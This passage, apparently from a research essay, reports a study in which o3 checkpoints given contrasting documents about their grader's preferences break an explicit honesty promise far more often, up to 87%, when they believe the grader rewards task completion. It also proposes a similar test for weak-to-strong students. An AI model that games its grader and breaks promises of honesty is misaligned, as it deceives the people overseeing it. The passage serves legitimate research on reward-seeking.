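Real models may still represent their evaluators. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested whether a model acts on its beliefs about the grader that scores it in training. They fine-tuned two copies of the same model on different sets of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewards completing the task and the company's leadership prefers honesty. The other set reverses these preferences. The documents describe only what each party wants, so the copies have no examples of model behavior to imitate.

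They applied this method to two checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 from a reinforcement-learning run without safety training. In the test, the model must choose between keeping an explicit promise to be honest and breaking it to complete the task.

| Checkpoint | Breaks the promise if the grader rewards completion | Breaks the promise if the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

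The late checkpoint's behaviour depends heavily on its beliefs about the grader, so it must represent the grader in some way that affects its answers. Højmark and colleagues also cite Anthropic's finding that steering Claude Fable 5 against its internal representation of the grader changed its behaviour and lowered its reward in training. These accounts therefore don't suffice on their own for models trained extensively against evaluators. However, such models have been trained on a great many graded tasks, while a typical weak-to-strong student sees a few thousand labels and is given no description of the supervisor.

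Højmark and colleagues describe two parties with opposite preferences because a simpler version of the test failed. They had trained a model to please OpenAI's leadership, then gave it documents saying that EU law favours a certain coding style. The model inferred that the leadership must endorse EU law and adopted the style. Because it had attributed one party's preference to the other, the change in its behaviour didn't show whose approval it was seeking.

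The same method could test a weak-to-strong student. Before training on identical pseudolabels, one copy of the student would read documents that describe the labeller as an expert in law who is poor at medicine, and the other copy would read the reverse. If the student uses a model of its supervisor, each copy should make more of its errors in the subject the labeller supposedly doesn't understand, even where the pseudolabels contain no mistakes. If it only fits labels, the two copies should make much the same errors. The documents would have to leave out legal and medical facts, since these could change the student's own knowledge. Finding no difference would be hard to interpret unless the experimenter could show that the student connected the labeller in the documents with the labels it was learning from.
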